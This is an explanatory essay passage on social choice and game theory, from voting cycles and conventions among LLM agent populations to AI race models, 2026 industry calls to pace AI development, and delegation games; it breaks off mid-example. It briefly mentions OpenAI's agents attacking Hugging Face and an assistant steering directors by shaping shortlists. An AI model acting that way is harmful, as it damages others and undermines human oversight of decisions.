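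If three voters rank three options at random, with every ranking equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. The figure approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows, and it rises with the number of options. Real voters don't rank options at random. Cycles are rarer when voters agree on what the question is about, and more common when they are in conflict over who gets what, since a majority can always gain by taking from someone else. Voting records are a poor guide to how often cycles occur, because a board that stops after two votes never holds the third vote that would reveal the cycle.

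### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Boards vote on the reasons for a decision as well as on the decision itself. Suppose a company's directors agree that they should build a depot if and only if it would reduce late deliveries and the company can afford it.

| | Reduces late deliveries? | Affordable? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
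| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Every director is consistent, but majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare it with older results about preferences and return to a theorem they proved in 2002, which shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure always produces consistent group judgments if it allows members any consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally and applies the same rule to every proposition.

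The directors will build the depot if they vote on the premises and accept what follows, but not if they vote only on the conclusion. Both methods are reasonable, and anyone who knows the directors' opinions can get either result by choosing the method. Voting on premises can produce a goal that every member opposes, as it did for Pettit's hiring committee. Voting only on conclusions avoids this, but it leaves a group unable to give reasons that a majority accepts. It is also hard to sustain over time. If the board decided in January that the depot would reduce late deliveries and in March that the company could afford it, then in May it must either build the depot or contradict its earlier decisions.

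A condition similar to single-peaked preferences prevents the dilemma. It holds if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose opinions are consistent, so the majority's opinions are consistent too. These directors cannot form such a line because the two premises would put Ana in the middle, but she alone accepts the conclusion, which would put her at one end.

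If each director is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of opinions on the premises, the dilemma arises in 6 of 64 cases, or 9.4%. A larger group is not necessarily less likely to face it. If 30% of members accept both premises, 25% accept only the first, 25% accept only the second and 20% accept neither, then 55% accept each premise but 70% reject the conclusion.

### Conventions that form without a vote

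A group can have a goal that it never formally set itself. Chin and colleagues give the example of mathematics. An observer can infer from what mathematicians do that the field aims to discover mathematical truths. That goal grew out of the field's history and the goals of many people and institutions.

Game theory can model how a shared pattern can form in this way as a *coordination game*, in which players do best by matching each other, like the two drivers who had to meet at a depot. If both depots saved the same amount of time, meeting at either would be an equilibrium, and the drivers' payoffs would be the same at both. A *convention*, such as driving on the left, is a pattern that everyone expects in such a situation, although another would have worked equally well.

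Suppose many drivers try to meet in random pairs and remember their last few attempts. A driver who meets a partner goes back to the same depot next time, and one who misses a partner tries the depot where the partner went. If one depot happens to become slightly more popular, drivers who go there succeed more often, so more of them go there next time, until everyone does, even though each driver only wanted to meet the next partner.

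Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a game of this kind with language models. Each population was usually 24 copies of one model. Two randomly picked agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt gave an agent its last five interactions and its score over them, but did not mention a wider population. The researchers shuffled the list of letters every time so that its order could not guide the choice.

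Populations of all four models converged on a single letter, three of them within 15 rounds of 24 interactions. Llama-2-70b-Chat, the oldest model, took longer. Populations also converged with 200 agents and with all 26 letters of the alphabet.

Some letters won much more often than others, and the preferences of individual agents did not fully explain why. To find the cause, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance, but populations of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M. The bias appeared by the third interaction. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the mirror-image history would have chosen Q just as often, but it did so only 45% of the time. Testing single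 agents with no history would not have revealed this bias.

The researchers then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding committed agents that always used the other letter. In laboratory experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can change a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama-2-70b-Chat. The share also depended on the letter, because conventions that formed more easily were harder to overturn. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents.

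Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models recognise the game and reproduce conventions from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in their *Reply*, answer that knowing the game does not tell an agent which letter will win. They report that the models, when asked whether they faced one partner or a population, always answered one partner. They also argue that an agent following a memorised script should have kept to the settled letter instead of giving way to a minority. The reply is persuasive about the bias and the tipping. It is weaker on convergence itself, because convergence mostly requires a habit of repeating whatever worked, and a model could well have learned that habit from texts about such games.

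*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) supports part of each side's case. In a similar game run on 12 small open-weight models, conventions formed in ten of them. Six of the ten converged by the earliest point the test could detect. In the five of these with full records, the agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first 20 interactions. When each agent received the names in a different order, these five still settled on the same name as one another, but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. So the agents shared a preference for a particular name, but also adjusted to one another somewhat, which the fixed list had hidden. The original experiment had shuffled its lists from the start.

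Here too, a committed minority of AI agents could overturn a convention, but no single threshold applied to every model. Two models changed convention with a minority of 20%, five needed 30% or more, and two did not change even at 40%. None matched the 21–25% that Bin Tareaf takes as the human range. Bin Tareaf also cautions that results from small models do not show how leading models behave.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) examines how a population's size affects which of two words its members settle on. The study recorded how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they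 had none. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight" individually, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Chance mattered less in larger groups. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. Above some size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, all runs that reached agreement settled on the same word. Testing the whole population therefore makes it possible to predict its choice, even when that choice is not what its members initially preferred.

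### When software drafts the options

Chin and colleagues warn about organisations that take their stated objectives from strategic plans written by AI. They argue that AI planning tools usually optimise for what is easy to measure over a short period, such as revenue growth, cost reduction and market share. The organisation's official goals may then drift from its values without any single decision being clearly wrong.

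Voting theory shows how this could happen even if people vote on everything. Suppose a software assistant gives the three directors a shortlist of two projects. Trucks would beat the depot, the depot would beat wages, and wages would beat trucks, so the choice of shortlist determines the winner. The assistant could steer the result without any aim of its own, simply by consistently leaving out whichever project is hardest to measure. Directors who are used to watching the chair for signs of self-interest may not think to look for this tendency.

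Chin and colleagues suggest that AI systems might supply analysis for strategic goals without proposing the goals themselves. This would stop an assistant from writing the shortlist, but its analysis would still supply premises for the board's decision. If most directors conclude from the assistant's figures that the depot would reduce late deliveries, and a different majority concludes that the company can afford it, a board that votes on each premise separately will choose the depot.

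The experiments on conventions give a reason to test groups of AI agents that prepare plans together, as well as each agent alone. However, the experiments used letters, names and pairs of words, and business plans differ from these because some plans are better than others. These differences in quality may lead the agents to a good plan and leave less room for arbitrary bias, or they may make a biased choice look well reasoned.

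Chin and colleagues note that software can also show people options they would have missed, as a navigation system does when it finds a way around a closed road. If the assistant adds a fourth project to the directors' own list, they can still choose any project they had listed. The danger is that the assistant's list replaces theirs, so they could write their own before reading it. They could also vote on every pair of projects instead of stopping after two votes. With three projects this takes one extra vote, and it would show them that the majority has no favourite and that they need some other way to decide.

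## Outcomes that every participant would reject

Directors who vote on every pair of projects at least discover that they disagree. Competing firms rarely vote on anything together. Each makes its own decision, and the decisions can combine into a result that all of them would have voted against. The argument that this can happen to people who all choose sensibly has four premises:

1. Each player chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do.
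2. The players cannot bind one another to an agreement.
3. They choose only once, so nobody can reward or punish a choice later.
4. Their individually best choices combine into an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available outcome.

If all four hold, every player ends up with a result it would reject and cannot correct alone. By Chin and colleagues' definition, no player controls whether the group reaches the better outcome, although it is attainable and every player prefers it.

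### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two delivery companies each decide whether to limit their drivers' hours. If only one sets limits, the other can undercut it and take its customers. If both allow long hours, neither gains customers, and both pay for accidents and for replacing exhausted drivers.

| | B limits hours | B works long hours |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits hours** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A works long hours** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

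Company A does better with long hours whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B limits hours, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. The same is true for B, so both work long hours and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both limiting hours. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, the best-known *social dilemma*. In a social dilemma, when all players make the choice that is best for themselves, they all end up worse off than in another available outcome.

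The arithmetic is correct, but real situations may not satisfy its premises, including self-interest. A payoff is supposed to include everything a player cares about, so if the managers also care about the other company, the numbers in the table are wrong. Suppose each company adds to its own payoff a fraction w of the other's. Limiting hours is then the best response to a rival that limits them if 3 + 3w ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3, and to a rival with long hours if 5w ≥ 1 + w, or w ≥ 1/4. Goodwill therefore removes the dilemma if w is at least 2/3, because limiting hours is then best whatever the rival does. A company that cares half as much about its rival as about itself would still exploit a rival that limited its hours.

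A binding agreement would remove it too. If a regulator fined each company more than 2 for working long hours, limiting hours would be each company's best choice whatever its rival did.

The last premise refers only to the players. Two shops that keep undercutting each other may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. An outcome that every participant would reject can therefore still be good for everyone else, so when someone complains about a "race to the bottom", it is worth asking whether they are one of the participants.

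### The stag hunt

Now suppose the two companies could build a joint sorting centre, which works only if both invest. A company that stays out keeps its present business, and does slightly better if its rival invests alone and loses the money.

| | B invests | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A stays out** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. Both investing and both staying out are equilibria. If A thinks B will invest with probability p, A expects 4p from investing and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from staying out. Investing is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. If each company thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will invest, both will reason correctly and stay out.

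The two games need different remedies because cooperation fails for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that is certain its rival will limit its hours gains 2 by not doing the same, so information doesn't help and somebody has to change the payoffs. In the stag hunt, the payoffs don't need to change, but each company needs assurance, meaning good evidence that the other will invest. A promise is weak evidence, because even a company that plans to stay out gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival believes the promise and invests. A visit to the rival's building site would be stronger evidence.

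Assurance becomes harder with more players. If six companies must all invest, and each of the other five does so independently with probability q, then q⁵ must be at least 2/3, so q must be at least about 92%.

### When the players meet again

Companies set their drivers' hours every month, so it is unrealistic to assume that they choose only once. The *discount factor* δ is the value of a payoff next month as a fraction of the same payoff now. It is low if a company is impatient or may soon be out of business. Suppose each company in the prisoner's dilemma limits its drivers' hours until the other breaks the limit, then sets long hours forever.

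Keeping to the limit earns 3 every month, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it earns 5 once and then 1 every month, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping to the limit is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Cooperation can therefore last without a contract if each participant values next month's payoff at least half as much as this month's.

The calculation assumes that each company immediately sees what the other has done. If it takes k months to notice cheating, the company that cheats earns 5 in each of those months, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. With a delay of four months, δ must be at least 0.84. Cooperation also breaks down if both companies know which month will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in that month, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the month before, and so on back to the first month.

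Repeating the game does not remove the bad equilibrium, because working long hours is still the best response to a rival that always does so. With δ = 3/4, two companies that both cooperate conditionally average 3 each a month, and two that never cooperate average 1 each. If only one cooperates conditionally, it averages 0.75 and its rival averages 2. These payoffs form a stag hunt, in which cooperating conditionally is worthwhile if the probability that the other company does so is at least 1/5. Assurance can therefore help even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the players will meet again and can observe each other's actions.

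### How much the players lose

The *price of anarchy* is the ratio of the total cost of the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel from one town to another by either of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it.

The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so everyone takes it and the journey lasts an hour. If only a fraction x took it, the average journey would last x² + (1 − x) hours, which has a minimum of 3/4 of an hour at x = 1/2. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

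On any given day, half the drivers would still spend an hour on the wide road, so they would have no reason to prefer this better arrangement. But if the drivers took turns, everybody would average 45 minutes. Tolls or central direction of some drivers could produce the same split.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a road network where delays rise linearly with traffic. The ratio can be much higher when congestion sets in suddenly. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, so that it stayed fast until it was nearly full, the ratio would be about 3.5. How much players lose by choosing separately depends on how sharply each one's choice hurts the others.

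### A better tool that leaves both firms worse off

In Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. One firm, chosen at random, hires first, and the other hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest. Under fairly general assumptions about ranking errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the algorithm can be accurate enough that both firms adopt it, even though both would hire better people on average if neither did.

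For example, suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. For each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order, the staff are half as likely to produce it, and the algorithm is 0.46 times as likely. The staff then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives one firm's average payoff.

| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
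|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its staff** | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 127.7 | 123.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. When both firms switch from staff to the algorithm, the firm that hires first gets a slightly better person, worth 147 on average instead of 143. But the firm that hires second no longer gets a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates. It hires the algorithm's second choice, worth 100 on average, when its own staff would have found someone worth 105.

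The loss here is small and occurs only under narrow conditions. If the algorithm ranked the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time, both firms would gain from it, and below about 59.3% only one of them would use it. The problem is hard to control because a careful trial would not reveal it. A firm that tested the algorithm while its rival still relied on staff would see its payoff rise from 124.1 to 127.7.

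### Models of the race to build AI

People now most often apply these ideas to the race between companies to build more capable AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal model. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams.

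Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win. But the team would have won one time in n without the cut, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose full safety.

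With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and disaster follows half the time. With five teams, it follows 80% of the time. If two teams have an enmity of only 1/2, they take every precaution and the risk is zero. Information can increase the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and to the same level if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

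Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster labs develop AI when each sets its own pace. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three.

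Gan's central quantity is a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for a lab to accept the delay. For labs that follow a common rule, the hurdle equals the monthly discount rate r. For N racing labs, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab bears only 1/N of the danger its speed creates.

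| Three labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Duration (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Choosing separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Following a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The duration runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that racing labs would choose 50%, so these numbers are not forecasts. The comparison between rows is more informative, although it also depends on the assumptions. A milder rule that delayed arrival by at most 12 months would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. Labs would not keep a pledge to follow the common rule, because each would gain by speeding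 up again. If every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk of the race would fall to 54%, and the labs would offset part of the benefit by racing faster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a lower rate β. The *effective hazard* measures how dangerous a race from the threshold would be. Advancing only as fast as safety, which the paper calls pacing, is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is an equilibrium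 if the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Above 1, racing regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms face something like a stag hunt, because both prefer pacing together but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. With a hazard of 0.9, for example, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither would reject that outcome. People outside the game might, but the model includes only the firms' profits.

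Labs in Gan's model cannot keep a pledge that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model often can, mainly because Gan's labs each choose one constant share of research and never respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down when a rival does and speed up when it cheats. This difference also explains why Armstrong and colleagues find information harmful while Fudenberg and Koh recommend transparency. When teams choose only once, knowing a rival's strength only gives them a reason to gamble, whereas seeing a rival's actions in a continuing race makes a threat to respond effective. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms can hide their progress for some time before release, pacing survives at intermediate levels of risk only when that time is short enough.

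In the same economists' earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, and if they cannot observe each other well, each may hold out in the hope that the other stops first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two identical players. It describes this as a fair picture of the United States and China but acknowledges that the real race may have more than two players.

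All these models assume that greater safety means less speed or profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which competition leads some firms to invest more in safety rather than less. Businesses that build products on a language model generally invest more in safety when they compete than would maximise the industry's profits. The model's supplier may still invest too little, because others receive part of the benefit. Competition may therefore do more to prevent toxic chatbot output than to prevent a catastrophe that nobody can price.

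People respond to risk less predictably than the firms in these models do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants who fell behind tended to turn to unsafe development, but the data did not support the researchers' expectation that behaviour would differ between levels of risk. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has AI models play the same game, a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe choice adds to the player's own risk of losing everything. Because players endanger only themselves, the experiment is a better test of how people respond to a rival's lead than of whether they hold back to avoid a shared disaster.

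### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automation of AI research. Fortune (2026) pointed out that they were not asking any company to slow down yet. Axios named the game in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

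On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators with employee-level access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction correct but wanted the details worked out, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei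 but said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Development continued. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as voluntary (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It commits them to internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. It sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that everything was now happening faster. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI.

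The calls to slow down don't show whether the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In both games, a player gains when the others cooperate, whatever it does itself, so a lab in either would want to persuade its rivals to slow down. Better evidence would come from a lab that could verify that its rivals had slowed. If that lab slowed down too, that would point to a stag hunt, and if it took the lead instead, to a prisoner's dilemma. The labs have not agreed on a speed limit, so there has been nothing to verify.

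Amodei's first step suits a stag hunt, since evaluators who can see inside every lab would assure each one that the others were slowing down. They would also catch cheating sooner, which helps in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Legal speed limits would work in either game, if governments enforced them. Musk's remark about research is harder to reconcile with a stag hunt, unless he meant only that he didn't expect the others to slow down.

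Labs may also disagree about which game they are playing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether pacing can last depends on the effective hazard, so a lab that thinks catastrophe is likely may be willing to slow down if others do, while a lab that thinks it unlikely prefers to race. A frightening incident could bring their views closer together. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, made this argument in NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), saying that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made pacing agreements between American labs "more viable".

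*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination will need government support. Antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals because they usually hurt customers, but here it could keep the companies in a dilemma that also endangers people who are not their customers.

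### Whether the race is partly rhetoric

Every payoff in these accounts comes from participants or from economists who had to guess. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives produce a dangerous race, but notes that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers several readings of Amodei's essay, including the suspicion that it was marketing for the share sale, and takes him at his word. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms.

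A leading company can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, so these suspicions are reasonable. But they do not show that the danger is invented, because an executive can benefit from a rule and still be right that everyone needs it.

Another form of the objection concerns the word "race". A company that says "if we stop, someone worse will continue" is describing its own choice as one that its rivals forced on it. Amodei uses a version of this argument when he says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yet Alberto considers China too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead. If that is right, competition with China explains less of the hurry than competition among American labs does. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab usually shares responsibility for the result by Braham and van Hees's test, because it had a reasonable, though expensive, alternative.

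Talk of a race can also help to create one. In the stag hunt above, a player should stop cooperating if such talk lowers their estimate of the probability that the others will cooperate from 70% to 60%. It changes nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the best choice does not depend on what the others do. Amodei also thinks competition can push companies toward safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If so, some safety measures are in a firm's own interest, and firms need no agreement to adopt them. That seems more plausible for publishing research on risks than for giving up a year's lead.

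### How AI models choose in these games

As companies and governments consult AI models about such decisions, how those models tend to choose begins to matter. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios. The researchers started from 1,612 entries in a database of AI risks, and GPT-5.1, a language model, classified 604 of them as involving strategic interaction. GPT-5.1 then wrote stories that fitted six simple games and scored them for realism and correct structure, so that the researchers could discard the weak ones. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. The model being tested usually decided for both sides, without communication, and the main score was how often it reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

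The average was 61%. It was 47% in the prisoner's dilemma, 57% in the stag hunt and 77% in *chicken*, a game in which the worst result for both comes when neither gives way. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash chose roughly as a textbook player would, cooperating when that could be its best response and seldom otherwise. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, cooperating less often in the game where cooperation can be an equilibrium. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its score. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the variation between models is more useful than the individual figures.

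The way the games were presented changed the models' choices. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, 14 models reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often on average in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models chose the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A test with abstract payoff tables would therefore misrepresent how the same model advises a minister, and a minister's staff could shift the advice by adding a table.

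The researchers also tested six models with an added prompt paragraph that described one of five arrangements. A mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62%. Contracts raised it by only 3 points overall, and in chicken they increased collisions from 6% to 38%, as models told that the other side would give way often went straight ahead. Non-binding messages increased collisions to 26%. Assurance that the other player will cooperate helps in a stag hunt but is dangerous in chicken, so a remedy that works in one game can worsen outcomes in another. However, the models only read descriptions of these arrangements, and nobody enforced a contract or collected a penalty.

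Having one model play both sides probably inflates the scores. When different models faced each other, the score fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. A government that relies on a cooperative model may do badly against a government that uses a different model, though it does well against one that uses the same model.

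## Handing decisions to agents that act for us

A government that asks an AI model for advice can ignore the answer. It gives up that option if it lets the model decide, as people already do when they let software book a meeting or set a price. An *agent* makes decisions on behalf of a *principal*. Economists have mostly studied one principal with one agent, such as an owner and a manager whom the owner cannot watch all day. If several principals delegate, their agents also have to deal with one another.

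*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this situation as a *delegation game*, in which only the agents can move but the outcomes matter to their principals. It combines two games with the same strategies. The agents' game has the payoffs that the agents act on, and the principals' game has the payoffs that the principals receive from the same outcomes.

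### Two cars and their passengers

In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. Each car's payoff is 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront road. If both cars take the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road.

| Cars' payoffs | Car 2: autobahn | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
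| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3. They would average 4 if they took different roads.

The passengers have their own preferences, and the first one likes the sea.

| Passengers' payoffs | Car 2: autobahn | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: autobahn** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

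The passengers average 2.5 when both cars take the autobahn. They would average 5 if the first car took the beachfront and the second took the autobahn. Teaching the cars to cooperate would not be enough to achieve this, because the cars average 4 whether they take these routes or swap them, and the passengers average only 3 if the cars swap.

Sourbut and colleagues call it a *control* problem when an agent does not act on its principal's preferences, and a *cooperation* problem when agents fail to work well together. Control in this sense is narrower than a principal's ability to achieve its goals, which depends on solving both problems. The researchers divide each problem into alignment (what the agents want) and capability (how well they pursue it), which gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

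| Measure | What it asks | The two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | Does the agent want what its principal wants? | 1/3 and 5/6 |
| Individual capability | How good is the agent's reply to what the others are doing? | 1 and 1 |
| Collective alignment | Do the agents want the same things as one another? | 1/3 |
| Collective capability | How far do the agents improve on the worst equilibrium? | 0 |

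Measuring individual alignment requires a common scale because payoffs have no natural unit. In the worked example, Sourbut and colleagues rescale each player's payoffs to run from −1 to 1, find the outcome on which principal and agent differ most, and subtract half that difference from 1. The first passenger and their car differ most on the passenger's favourite outcome, in which the passenger has the beachfront road to themselves. It scores 1 for the passenger and −1/3 for the car, a difference of 4/3, so their alignment is 1/3. A score of 1 is meant to indicate identical preferences and 0 exactly opposite ones, but strictly this requires a distance measure that takes every outcome into account.

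An agent's individual capability is where its payoff falls, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the worst and best it could get given what the others do. An agent that could get anything from 0 to 10 and gets 9 scores 0.9. Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total, and gives more weight to agents with more at stake. Collective capability is 0 if the agents do no better than the worst equilibrium, and 1 if they do as well as their individual abilities allow. With a collective capability of 0.5, the two cars would average at least 3.5. The measure does not depend on how the agents achieve their result, whether by talking, signing contracts or following a convention.

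The alignment measures correspond to what Chin and colleagues call vertical and horizontal goal alignment. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent, meaning that any one can take any value while the others stay fixed. A system can therefore score well on three of them and badly on the fourth.

### When every agent does its job

In the car example, aligning each car better with its own passenger would have been enough. If each car had shared its passenger's preferences, the beachfront would never have been the worse choice for the first car, nor the autobahn for the second, and the passengers could have received payoffs of 4 and 6.

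Their Lemma 2 shows that this does not hold in general. Principals can lose almost everything even if each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always makes the best reply. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma, which could have these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

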